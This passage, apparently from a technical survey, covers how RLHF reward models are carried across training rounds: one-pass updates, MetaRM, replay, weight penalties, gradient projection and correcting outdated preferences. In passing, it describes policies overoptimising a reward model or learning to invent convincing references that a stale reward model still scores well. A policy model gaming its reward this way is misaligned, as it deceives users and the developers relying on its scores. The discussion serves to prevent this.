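Training on each label once and then discarding it works well in these experiments, but the weights don't retain all the useful information in the old labels. What is missing is clearest in a simpler kind of reward model, where the mathematics can be worked out in full. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid storing old labels and retraining on them in every round. The first version of their paper, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, describes the method.

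The method assumes that the backbone is fixed and only the head, with its d weights, learns. For each answer, the backbone produces d numbers, called the answer's features. The method also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one true set of weights, θ*, that never changes.

The usual way to estimate those weights is to fit them to all the labels so far, which means going back over every old label whenever new ones arrive. Li and colleagues instead process each label once. Let z be the first answer's features minus the second's, p the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and y the label (1 if it did win, 0 if it lost). The update is

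new θ = θ − η H⁻¹ (p − y) z

where η is the step size. H is a matrix, a square table of d × d numbers, which grows with each label:

new H = H + p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here z zᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in z. The full method adds the current label's contribution to H before each step. If the step takes θ outside a permitted range, the method brings it back into that range.

H measures how much information the labels so far provide about each weight or combination of weights. Dividing by H makes the steps smaller where the labels have provided more information.

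Suppose the reward model has only two features, correctness and length, and both weights are 0.8. It has seen 1,000 pairs that differed by 1 in correctness and 10 that differed by 1 in length. Each of these pairs adds 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21, to the certainty of its feature, so the certainty is about 214 for correctness and 2.1 for length. Now a labeler contradicts the model on a new pair. With a step size of 1, the update depends on which feature the pair differs in:

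| The new pair differs in | Change in the weight, with H | Change in the weight, with plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Length | 0.29 | 0.007 |

With H, one surprising label barely changes a weight estimated from 1,000 labels, but it changes a weight estimated from 10 labels by more than a third. Plain gradient descent changes both by the same amount, because the two weights are equal and it uses no other information about the earlier labels.

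This is the many-feature version of the one-number calculation, in which an old estimate worth m labels should get a weight of m/(m + n) against n new ones. A developer who inherits only the estimate doesn't know m, but H provides it separately for each direction. If the labels were numerical ratings and the loss were the squared error, combining the new data with the old model's weights and H would give exactly the same result as refitting on all the data. The Bradley-Terry loss isn't quadratic, so here the result is an approximation.

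Li and colleagues prove that the approximation is good enough for learning to succeed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights satisfy

√((θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)) ≤ C √d (log(t/δ))²

after every label t, where C is a constant. In a direction where the certainty is h, the error is therefore at most the right-hand side divided by √h. Four times the certainty halves the possible error, apart from the slow growth of the logarithm. The limit is loose in directions that few labels have explored. If a new policy starts writing answers that differ in such a direction, the old labels offer little protection, however many there were.

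This limit is also tighter than the one earlier work proved for refitting on all the data, by a factor that grows with the largest possible gap between two scores and is about 55 for a gap of 8. But this factor compares only the proven limits, and refitting may do much better in practice than its limit.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that it does. They trained reward models on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (d = 4,096), using 6,400 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They picked the pairs either at random or by choosing those the current model was most uncertain about. The table gives average accuracy and training time over five runs.

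| How they picked pairs | Retraining on all labels so far | One-pass updates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.51%, 4,876 seconds | 68.97%, 1,456 seconds |
| By uncertainty | 69.82%, 4,982 seconds | 70.43%, 1,489 seconds |

Compared with retraining, the one-pass method was about half a point less accurate with random pairs and about half a point more accurate with uncertain pairs. Both differences could be noise, since the runs varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points, but the one-pass method took less than a third of the time in both cases. This small experiment separates two changes that DeepMind's system combined. Updating without old labels saved computation with little or no loss of accuracy, and any saving in labels came from choosing the pairs. Li and colleagues say that training on their 6,400 chosen pairs worked about as well as ordinary training on 30,000.

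The method is harder to apply to a full reward model. For a head with 4,096 features, H has about 16.8 million entries and fits in 67 MB, regardless of the number of labels. For all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even for the head alone, Li and colleagues approximated the effect of H in their experiments instead of computing the whole matrix. Training the backbone also changes the features, so a matrix built from the old features would gradually stop describing the new ones.

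The assumption that people's standard never changes matters more. Because H only grows, later labels move the weights less and less, which is right only if the standard is fixed. A developer who expects a shift could reduce the certainty before each round, using the same reasoning as in the one-number case. A certainty of 214 corresponds to an error variance of 1/214, or about 0.0047. If the true weight has typically moved by 0.1 since the last round, that adds 0.1 squared, or 0.01, to the variance, and the certainty falls to about 68. The next label should then move the weight about three times as far. Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this variant.

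DeepMind's 100 small networks also preserve an estimate of uncertainty from batch to batch, measured by how much their predictions differ. Asghari and colleagues use it only to choose which answers the judge should compare. Training updates the main reward model in the same way on every label, whether the label concerns something the model has learned from thousands of comparisons or something new. Nothing in this training keeps the model from forgetting what it learned from early batches, even though the policy may rarely write similar answers again.

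### Adapting a reward model without new labels

All the methods so far need a steady supply of new labels. A developer with a new policy but no budget for labels still has the old comparisons and can generate as many new answers as needed. Two methods use these comparisons and answers to update an existing reward model.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, start from the observation that, as a policy trains, the reward model gives more and more similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences. Each training step has four parts:

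1. The reward model scores several answers that the current policy has written to the same prompt, and the developers compute how far apart the scores are.
2. They make a temporary copy of the weights and adjust it to push those scores further apart.
3. They compute the ordinary preference loss on a batch of old labelled pairs, using the temporary weights.
4. They apply the resulting correction to the original weights and discard the temporary ones.

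The new answers have no labels, so the reward model learns which answers are better only from the old pairs. According to Dou and colleagues' analysis, the temporary step gives more influence to old pairs that also help the model distinguish between the new answers. For instance, if the current policy's answers differ in how specific they are, an old pair about whether advice is specific enough might count for more.

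Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used Anthropic's 161,000 harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons for dialogue, and Stiennon and colleagues' labels for summaries. In every round, they generated new answers with the latest policy, trained the reward model on the original labels, and trained the policy again. On 100 prompts per task, people then compared the policy's answers with those of the model before RLHF.

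| Round | Harmlessness: wins / losses | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

The policies improved for three or four rounds without any new labels, then got slightly worse. A fall of 4 points on 100 prompts could easily be chance, but the win rate fell in the last round of all three tasks, and GPT-4's judgments of the same comparisons showed the same pattern. One would expect this if the old labels eventually provided no further information about the new answers.

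In their best rounds, the MetaRM policies also beat policies trained with ordinary RLHF. People preferred them by 58% to 18% for harmlessness, 67% to 5% for helpfulness and 54% to 27% for summaries, with ties making up the rest. This comparison favors MetaRM because the researchers picked its best round. They also don't seem to have compared MetaRM with several rounds of policy training on an ordinary reward model, so some of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

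Wider gaps between scores don't guarantee better judgement. Doubling every score would raise MetaRM's measure of separation without changing any rankings. Changes of scale probably don't explain the whole increase in separation, because the gaps were still more spread out after Dou and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. More separation is also the wrong goal when two answers are equally good. The most reassuring result is that MetaRM stayed about as accurate as ordinary training on held-out old pairs.

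MetaRM provides only indirect evidence about inheriting weights, because Dou and colleagues don't state clearly whether each round's reward model starts from the previous one. They report that accuracy rose in much the same way during every round's training. This fits a fresh start better, because an inherited model would already have most of its accuracy when training began.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, did inherit the weights. Their method, filtered reward fine-tuning, picks out the old comparisons that are most relevant to what the policy writes now:

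1. They pause the policy's training and have it answer the prompts in the stored preference data.
2. A separate network measures how similar each new answer is in style to the preferred and the rejected answer in the stored pair.
3. They keep the 2,000 pairs with the closest matches.
4. They train the reward model on those pairs and resume training the policy.

The first reward model starts from the fine-tuned language model. In the second iteration, the researchers select pairs again with the updated policy and continue training the same reward model. LRHP, described earlier, also selected old pairs by similarity, but it matched them to a sample of new labelled pairs. This method uses the policy's own answers to select pairs, so it needs no new labels.

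Krishna and Sahoo used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They tried four ways of filtering and compared the resulting policies with two policies from ordinary RLHF, one based on 2,000 random comparisons and the other on all 75,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which policy's answers were more helpful on 1,000 prompts.

| Which pairs they kept | Win rate against 2,000 random pairs: first → second iteration | Win rate against 75,000 pairs: first → second iteration |
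|---|---|---|
| Both answers similar to the policy's | 54% → 55% | 38% → 41% |
| Half by the preferred answer, half by the rejected one | 50% → 53% | 36% → 55% |
| Rejected answer similar | 53% → 57% | 37% → 55% |
| Preferred answer similar | 56% → 59% | 40% → 41% |

After the first iteration, all four policies clearly lost to the one based on 75,000 pairs. After the second, two of them beat it. The reward models for those two had trained on only 4,000 pairs, and fewer than 3,000 of the prompts were distinct, since 51% and 62% of the prompts in the two selections recurred. If this result held more generally, a small relevant selection could replace a large archive in training, although the archive would still have to be stored.

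There is good reason to doubt that it would. The filter that did best against the 2,000-pair baseline was among the worst against the 75,000-pair one, and two filters gained 18 or 19 points in an iteration where the other two gained 3 points or less. The choice of test prompts normally changes these figures by only a point or two, so differences between individual training runs probably explain much of the pattern. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that two iterations and one small model are a limited test.

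The second iteration also changed several things at once. The reward model started from its earlier weights and trained on another 2,000 pairs, which better matched the updated policy, and the policy got more training. Krishna and Sahoo didn't train a second reward model from scratch on the same selected pairs, which would have shown how much the inherited weights contributed.

Neither MetaRM nor filtered reward fine-tuning can detect a change in people's standards, because every judgement they use comes from old labels. They are most useful when the policy's outputs have changed but people's standards are the same. Even then, the policy may have learned a trick that no old pair covers, such as inventing convincing references, and only new labels would teach the reward model to penalise it.

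## Checking and protecting earlier preferences

When a reward model trains only on new labels, each training step can change how it ranks the old pairs as a side effect, but the loss doesn't reflect those changes. The loss would be the same whether the model still ranked every old pair correctly or had reversed them all.

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the side effect has a simple form. Call the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score the pair's gap. Let z be the gradient of that gap, a list of how much the gap would grow if each weight increased a little. A step on one new pair changes the gap of an old pair by about

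change in old gap = η (1 − p) (z_old · z_new)

Here η is the learning rate, and p is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice on the new pair. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, the step also widens the old gap, so new labels can improve accuracy on old ones. If it is negative, the step shrinks the old gap, and enough such steps reverse the old ranking.

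This can happen even when the new labels don't contradict the old ones. Suppose the latest policy rarely makes factual errors, so people mostly choose between its answers on style. If the backbone were fixed and the head had separate weights for correctness and style, training on these labels would not change the correctness weight. When the whole model is trained, many of the same backbone weights help represent both, so a step that improves the style scores can disturb the correctness scores. The new batch also contains few pairs that would correct this.

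### Measuring what survives

Developers can detect forgetting by holding out some labels from every round and testing each new reward model on all the held-out sets. This invented example has three rounds:

| Reward model after | Round 1 labels | Round 2 labels | Round 3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 72% | 60% | 55% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 71% | 61% |
| Round 3 | 64% | 70% | 70% |

Each column follows one set of preferences over time. A common definition compares the latest accuracy with the best earlier one:

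forgetting on round j = highest earlier accuracy on round j − latest accuracy on round j

After round 3, forgetting is 72 − 64 = 8 points for round 1 and 71 − 70 = 1 point for round 2, an average of 4.5 points. With 1,000 held-out pairs per round and two reward models that disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. The 8-point drop is therefore too large to be chance, though the 1-point drop could be.

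The entries above the diagonal measure zero-shot transfer, which is the model's accuracy on a round's labels before it trains on them. This accuracy is 60% for round 2 and 61% for round 3, or 10 and 11 points above guessing. A round that inherits the previous round's weights starts at this accuracy.

Zero-shot accuracy can even be below 50%. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The policy's scores are its probabilities relative to those of a fixed base model. After training on harmlessness comparisons, one policy ranked only 38.1% of helpfulness pairs correctly. Training on helpfulness labels raised this to 57.8%, while the average score gap on harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 to 0.707. Accuracy on the earlier goal stayed above 50% in both training orders, at 61.4% and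 55.4%. Score gaps can shrink substantially before many rankings reverse, so developers should track them as well as accuracy, after putting the scores on a common scale.

Noisy labels can hide forgetting. If a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong at random, an 8-point fall in true accuracy appears as a 4-point fall in measured accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* describes an experiment in which three annotators judged each pair. On test data with one randomly chosen label per pair, training barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to between 70.6% and 71.0%. Single labels would hide a loss of accuracy in the same way, so it is worth paying for several labels per pair on at least part of each held-out set.

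Low forgetting isn't enough either, because a reward model can achieve it by learning nothing new. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), policies trained on a sequence of reasoning tasks with checkable answers forgot little, yet ended up worse than a policy trained on all the tasks together. Much of the remaining gap came from how well they learned each new task. A reward model trained afresh on all labels provides the same kind of benchmark. If it reached 73% in every column of the invented table, the inherited model would be 3 points behind even on the latest round.

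### What Meta's four batches show

Meta published a table of this kind for the reward models in *CharacterFlywheel*. Each cell below gives accuracy on static chat, where annotators judged the last answer in an existing conversation, followed by accuracy on interactive chat, where they talked to the model themselves. All the batches are from 2024.

| Latest batch in training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
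|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on old batches stayed steady, and the largest drop by the end was 1.3 points, on October's interactive data. Meta's researchers say that new data did not noticeably improve accuracy on old batches. There may have been a small improvement, though, since accuracy on the first three batches rose by an average of 2.0 points for static chat and 1.4 for interactive chat between when Meta added each batch and December.

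The researchers take this as a sign that the reward model retained earlier knowledge, but it supports keeping old labels rather than inheriting weights. They started their preference models from Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on the consolidated data, which implies that no version inherited the previous one's weights. Even with inherited weights, the December model would still have had September's labels to learn from, because each version's training data included all the earlier batches.

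The table suggests that a reward model that inherited the November weights would have started the next round at 61.9% on December's static chat and 54.6% on its interactive chat. Adding the December labels to the training data raised each score by about 12 points, so the earlier weights lacked much of the information needed for that batch.

A single pooled score can hide both poor transfer to new labels and forgetting on a small old batch. The September model scored 65.2% on a static test set drawn from all the data up to December, but averaged only 60.8% over the four batches. That test set probably contained a large share of older data.

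### How much an inherited reward model forgets

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *CPPO*, which presents a method for training a policy and its reward model on one set of preferences after another. They divided a public version of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons by topic. They first trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters on 52,243 comparisons about relationship posts. They then continued training from those weights on 40,291 comparisons about other topics, such as books, travel and cooking, without the earlier data.

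The model's accuracy on relationship posts fell 4.7 points, from 74.4% to 69.7%, while it reached 75.0% on the new topics. It kept about four-fifths of its earlier advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The test set had more than 45,000 pairs for relationship posts, so chance differences in the test sample can't explain the fall, although forgetting might be somewhat greater or smaller in another training run.

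A typical project could see less or more forgetting than Zhang and colleagues did. They made five passes over each set of labels, and a single pass would probably overwrite less. But only the topic changed between their two tasks, while the instructions for judging a summary presumably stayed the same, so forgetting could be greater in a project that changes its instructions too. They also didn't train a fresh reward model on the second set alone, so the experiment measures the loss from reusing the weights but not the gain.

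### Replaying old labels

The simplest protection is replay, which puts old pairs back into the loss. In the example of five rounds of 10,000 labels each, replaying 5% of every earlier batch would mean training on 55,000 labels in total instead of 150,000.

Replay requires developers to store some or all of the earlier preference data. If they keep the same 500 pairs from round 1, they can delete the other 9,500, but the reward model will have trained on those 500 pairs five times by the end of round 5. Drawing a new sample each round reduces the repetition but requires keeping the whole archive. A random sample can also miss rare preferences. If round 1 contained 40 labels about medical advice, a 5% sample would include about two of them, so developers may want to keep all the labels on subjects where a mistake would be serious.

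The evidence on how much old data to replay comes from experiments on policies. *COPR* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy first on dialogue, then on summaries, then on film reviews. With 1% of the old data stored, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fall was 0.022 with 2%, 0.029 with 5% and 0.019 with 10%. Storing more data helped overall, but not at every step, and small samples gave much of the benefit. Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of combining labels from several rounds, though they used fresh reward models.

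Repeated replay can cause overfitting because the preference loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. *COPR* avoids a similar problem in policies by storing targets for the old answers. For a reward model, developers could store the old model's gap for each replayed pair and penalise changes to it. If the old gap was 0.8, the penalty would be zero at 0.8 and grow as the gap moved above or below it, so further passes would not widen the gap.

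### Penalising distance from the old weights

A developer who can't keep any old text can instead make it costly for the weights to move:

loss = preference loss on new labels + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (new weight − old weight)²

The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the plain version, F is 1 for every weight. In importance-weighted versions, F is larger for the weights that mattered more to the earlier preferences. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates F from the squared gradients on the old labels. Memory aware synapses (MAS) bases F on how much the model's output changes when each weight changes, which requires old answers but no labels.

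The difference matters when only some preferences have changed. For example, a reward model might have one weight for correctness and one for length, both 0.8. A new batch contains few useful comparisons about correctness, and training on it alone would bring both weights to 0.2. Suppose the new labels act on each weight like a spring of stiffness 20 pulling it towards 0.2, and the penalty acts like a second spring pulling it back towards 0.8.

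| Penalty | Stiffness for correctness and length | Final correctness weight | Final length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain | 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance-weighted | 200 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The plain penalty leaves both weights halfway between their old values and the values the new data favors. The importance-weighted penalty mostly preserves the correctness weight, for which the old labels gave strong evidence, and lets the length weight adapt. One-pass updating of a linear head works on the same principle but uses a full matrix instead of a single importance value for each weight.

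For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, these penalties need another 16 GB of memory during training to hold a 16-bit copy of the old weights, and another 16 GB if the model also stores an importance value for each one. Developers have to calculate the importance values before deleting the old text. They also have to choose λ, usually by testing several values on held-out labels from both old and new rounds. AdamW's weight decay is not a substitute, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values.

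In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, MAS cut forgetting on relationship posts from 4.7 points to 2.4. It lowered accuracy on the new topics only slightly, from 75.0% to 74.8%.

Protecting the reward model with MAS also seems to have helped the policy. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the policies' summaries of relationship posts before and after the second task. The average score fell by 0.144 when the policy trained on the unprotected reward model, by 0.080 when it trained on the protected one, and by 0.061 when the researchers retrained on both sets of data together. The policy had no protection of its own in these runs, so the reward model's better retention probably accounts for most of the improvement from 0.144 to 0.080.

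### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection uses old pairs differently from replay. At each step, developers calculate two gradients, one for a batch of new labels and one for a batch of old labels. If a step along the new gradient would raise the old loss, they remove the part that conflicts:

g_projected = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] × g_old

They apply this only when g_new · g_old is negative. Otherwise the new step doesn't hurt the old pairs, and they leave it unchanged.

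For example, suppose a model with two weights has gradients g_new = (1, −2) for the new loss and g_old = (1, 1) for the old loss. Their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so they conflict. Since g_old · g_old = 2, the projected gradient is (1, −2) + ½ × (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5). With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would lower the new loss by about 0.05 and raise the old loss by about 0.01. The projected step lowers the new loss by about 0.045 and leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

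This guarantee holds only for small steps and for the old pairs in that batch. It can also fail under Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If Adam halved the first entry, the step would follow (0.75, −1.5), and the old loss would rise again. Like replay, the method needs stored labels throughout training. It also needs an extra gradient calculation at every step. Replay can improve accuracy on the old pairs, while projection is mainly meant to stop it from getting worse.

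*HPSv3++* (2026) applies this formula to a reward model for images. The training data for its predecessor, HPSv3, included no pictures from Qwen-Image, a newer and more capable image generator. The researchers generated six Qwen-Image pictures for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators chose the best and worst of each six, once for how well the pictures followed the prompt and once for appearance. Filtering left about 95,000 prompt-following pairs and 117,000 appearance pairs.

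The researchers also replaced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL backbone with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They adapted HPSv3 to the new backbone and continued training from those weights. In the first stage, they trained the whole model for one pass over 191,466 new pairs and used 285,000 of HPSv3's original training pairs for the projection. In the second, they froze most of the backbone and trained the head with a module that estimates how capable the image generator is. This stage used labelled appearance pairs and many unlabelled pictures.

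| Reward model | Old pairs | New pairs: appearance | New pairs: following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original backbone | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, new backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage, with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After both stages | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The first stage, which is the relevant one for inheritance, lost 1.1 points on the old pairs and gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new ones. The ablations don't include a run without projection, so they can't show that projection prevented forgetting. A single pass at a low learning rate may have caused little forgetting even without it.

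The researchers' label filtering probably helped too. They discarded a new pair when both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with the human label. This removes mistakes, but it also removes some of the pairs on which people's judgements really differed from the old reward model's. The remaining labels conflict less with the old preferences, so training on them causes less forgetting. The filter also favours the original HPSv3 on the new test pairs, which may explain part of its lead over the version with the new backbone.

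The jump to 86.7% on old pairs in the second stage is a different effect. That stage includes a ranking loss on pictures from different generators, and older preference datasets often compare such pictures. If the old test set does too, the model could have improved on it by learning to tell strong generators from weak ones. The final model was less accurate than HPSv3 on two older public benchmarks, by 0.8 points on ImageReward and 1.7 points on PickScore.

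### Protecting the policy instead

Most work on continual preference learning protects earlier preferences in the policy. *COPR* has the broadest comparison of the methods above, using policies that learned the three tasks by imitating people's preferred answers. The final scores are averages over the three tasks calculated from the published results.

| Protection | Average final score | Forgetting |
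|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.043 |
| Plain distance penalty | 0.728 | 0.024 |
| Penalty weighted by EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Penalty weighted by MAS | 0.734 | 0.014 |
| Gradient projection | 0.740 | 0.013 |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.743 | 0.018 |
| Training on all tasks together | 0.749 | – |

All five protections helped, and weighting the penalty by importance reduced forgetting further. The best methods differ only slightly, and the results come from scoring models rather than people. Replay had the best final score even though it forgot slightly more than three of the others, which again shows why forgetting can't be the only measure. The ranking may not carry over to reward models, which learn from comparisons and output a single score.

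COPR has no trained reward model to maintain, but it can't score new answers that nobody has ranked. The later version of the work, *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), turns people's rankings of answers into fixed scores and calculates how likely the best policy would be to give each answer. The policy trains to match these probabilities on new data. A sample of old answers acts as a constraint, whose weight rises automatically when the policy drifts from its earlier targets.

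*φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, also updates only the policy. It treats outputs that preserve earlier skills as preferred and outputs that show forgetting as rejected. The sequential training in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* also updates only a policy, but its implicit scores make the results somewhat more relevant to reward models.

Protecting only the policy is risky in RLHF. If the reward model no longer gives invented references low scores, further training can reward the policy for inventing them, and a penalty on changes to the policy's weights can only slow this. Forgetting in the policy is easier to repair as long as the reward model still gives the right scores.

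### When earlier preferences should go

All these protections help only if the old preferences are still right. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that need different treatment: a new domain, and a change in the right answers within a task the model already performs. A reward model for relationship posts should keep its earlier preferences when it moves on to cooking posts, but it should lose some of them when developers change their guidelines for the kind of answer it already judges.

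Meta faced the second situation. One version of its chat model used far too many emojis, so Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data mix to reduce them in the next versions. Its reward model also favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, which was a mistake from the start. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct this and added examples to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, although the figures don't separate the effect of the corrected reward model from that of the new examples.

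Retraining on all the preference data, old and new, may not remove an outdated preference. Suppose an archive has 8,000 pairs that differ in emoji use, and labelers chose the answer with more emojis in 70% of them. Under new guidelines, they choose it in only 30% of 2,000 new pairs. In the combined 10,000 pairs, the answer with more emojis wins 62% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a fresh reward model trained on all the pairs would score that answer about 0.49 higher, while one trained only on the new pairs would score it about 0.85 lower.

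Developers therefore have to remove or relabel the outdated pairs. If they then train the new reward model from scratch, the outdated labels don't affect it, unless developers also use scores or labels from an older reward model. If they reuse the old weights, they also need new labels that contradict the old preference.

Some protections make it easier than others to remove or correct outdated preferences. Developers can leave outdated pairs out of replay, or replay them with corrected labels. They can also exclude these pairs from the old batches used for gradient projection. A distance penalty is less selective because it pulls important weights back towards their old values, including weights that encode outdated preferences. Calculating importance only from labels that are still valid helps, but many weights will affect both good and bad preferences.

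The ordinary forgetting measure counts a successful correction as damage. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 held-out pairs from round 1 in the invented table should now have the opposite label. The 8-point fall could break down as follows:

| Held-out round 1 pairs | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 850 pairs whose labels are still valid | 620 | 605 |
| 150 outdated pairs, by their old labels | 100 | 35 |
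| 150 outdated pairs, by their corrected labels | 50 | 115 |
| All 1,000, by the old labels | 720 | 640 |
| All 1,000, by the corrected labels | 670 | 720 |

Accuracy fell from 72% to 64% when measured against the old labels, but rose from 67% to 72% against the corrected ones. The reward model lost only 15 of the 620 pairs it should have kept, and it now follows the new standard on most of the outdated pairs.

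To find those 150 pairs, developers can collect several labels for each pair under each set of guidelines, or select pairs whose responses differ in the feature the new guidelines mention. Asking one person to relabel each pair would produce many false changes, because two labelers disagree on about a quarter of comparisons even under the same guidelines.

For a more precise test, developers can take a few hundred answers, add emojis to a copy of each and compare the scores. If the average gap was 0.6 in favour of emojis before the update and is still 0.3 afterwards, half of the old preference remains. They should run the same test on a reward model trained from the original language model on corrected labels, because the language model may have a slight preference of its own.

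An old preference can also disappear from the scores but remain easy to bring back. To check, developers can train copies of both reward models on a small number of labels that follow the old preference. If the preference returns much faster in the inherited model, its weights still hold part of it, and a few mislabelled pairs in a later round could bring it back.

Preferences that change often might be better kept out of the weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers the current standard from examples of preferences in its input. Developers could then change the standard by replacing the examples, without any training. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, knowing which answers people chose may not be enough to infer their preferences correctly, but adding how long they took to decide can make up for this. Many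 existing preference datasets don't include response times, so developers would have to start recording them.

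## Comparing transfer methods fairly

Besides inheriting weights and retraining on old labels, developers can carry preferences from one round to the next by using the scores that old reward models give to new answers, or by averaging the weights of the models from several rounds.

| What carries over | How developers use it | What they have to keep | Reward models that score each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
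| Weights | Start the new reward model from the old one | The latest reward model | 1 |
| Old labels | Train on all of them again, or replay a sample | The labels and the text they refer to | 1 |
| Scores from old reward models | Label new pairs with them, or average them with the new model's scores | The old reward models | 1 if the old models only label pairs, or k in an average of k models |
| Averaged weights | Train a model each round, then average its weights with the earlier ones | The average so far | 1 |

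Experiments on transfer methods often change more than one thing at once. DeepMind's online version, for example, kept its reward model's weights from batch to batch, but its policy also changed 400 times as often as in the periodic version. A fair comparison changes one thing and holds the labels, the computation and the policy's answers fixed.

### Four rounds of fresh reward models

Wolf and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far, though it leaves out the first row of the table. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulated feedback. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model for five passes over its training labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.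 Every 300 steps, the gold reward model scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the training labels:

| Training data | Labels in the round 4 training set | Labels passed through training over four rounds, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Equal sample from every batch | 1,000 | 20,000 |
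| All batches together | 4,000 | 50,000 |

Training on all the batches gave the best gold scores, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone. The same ranking had already appeared in round 2. The lead from using all the batches was clearest when the policy had moved between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point, but its size is uncertain because Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold scores without listing them. All three methods avoided the first round's fall below zero at large distances.

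The overoptimisation that remained in round 4 fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues. With a few extra assumptions, their formula predicts that repeated rounds will reduce errors on unfamiliar answers but won't remove the error that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

All three methods used the same number of new labels, 4,000 in total, so the comparison is fair for a team whose main cost is labelling. The labels differed, because from round 2 on each method's own policy generated the answers, and this may explain part of the gap in gold scores. The methods also used different amounts of computation. In round 4, the model trained on all the labels took 625 training steps and the others about 156. The setting also favours old labels, because 3,000 of them are a large addition to a small batch of 1,000, and the judge's standard never changed, so none were out of date.

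The experiment started every reward model fresh, so it covered only the top row of the earlier two-by-two table of starting weights and training data. The weak result for the latest batch doesn't count against inheriting weights, because a fresh model trained on that batch has learned from only 1,000 labels, while an inherited one would have learned from all 4,000, one batch after another.

Wolf and colleagues did test inheritance for policies. Restarting every policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in round 2 and never recovered, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. A compromise did better:

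new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy

Policies that started this way improved from round to round, although the method couldn't fix runs that had overoptimised badly. I think this is weak evidence about reward models, because new human labels correct a reward model directly, while a policy improves only if its reward model is right and its answers are still varied enough to include better ones.

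### Averaging scores and averaging weights

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Developers usually average the scores. Scoring with k models takes k times as much computation for every answer the policy writes.

Averaging the weights avoids that cost. If φ₁ to φₖ are the weights of k reward models, the combined model has weights

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ) / k

In general, a network with averaged weights doesn't give the average of the networks' scores. But suppose all the models started from the same weights φ₀ and moved only a short distance. Each score is then approximately

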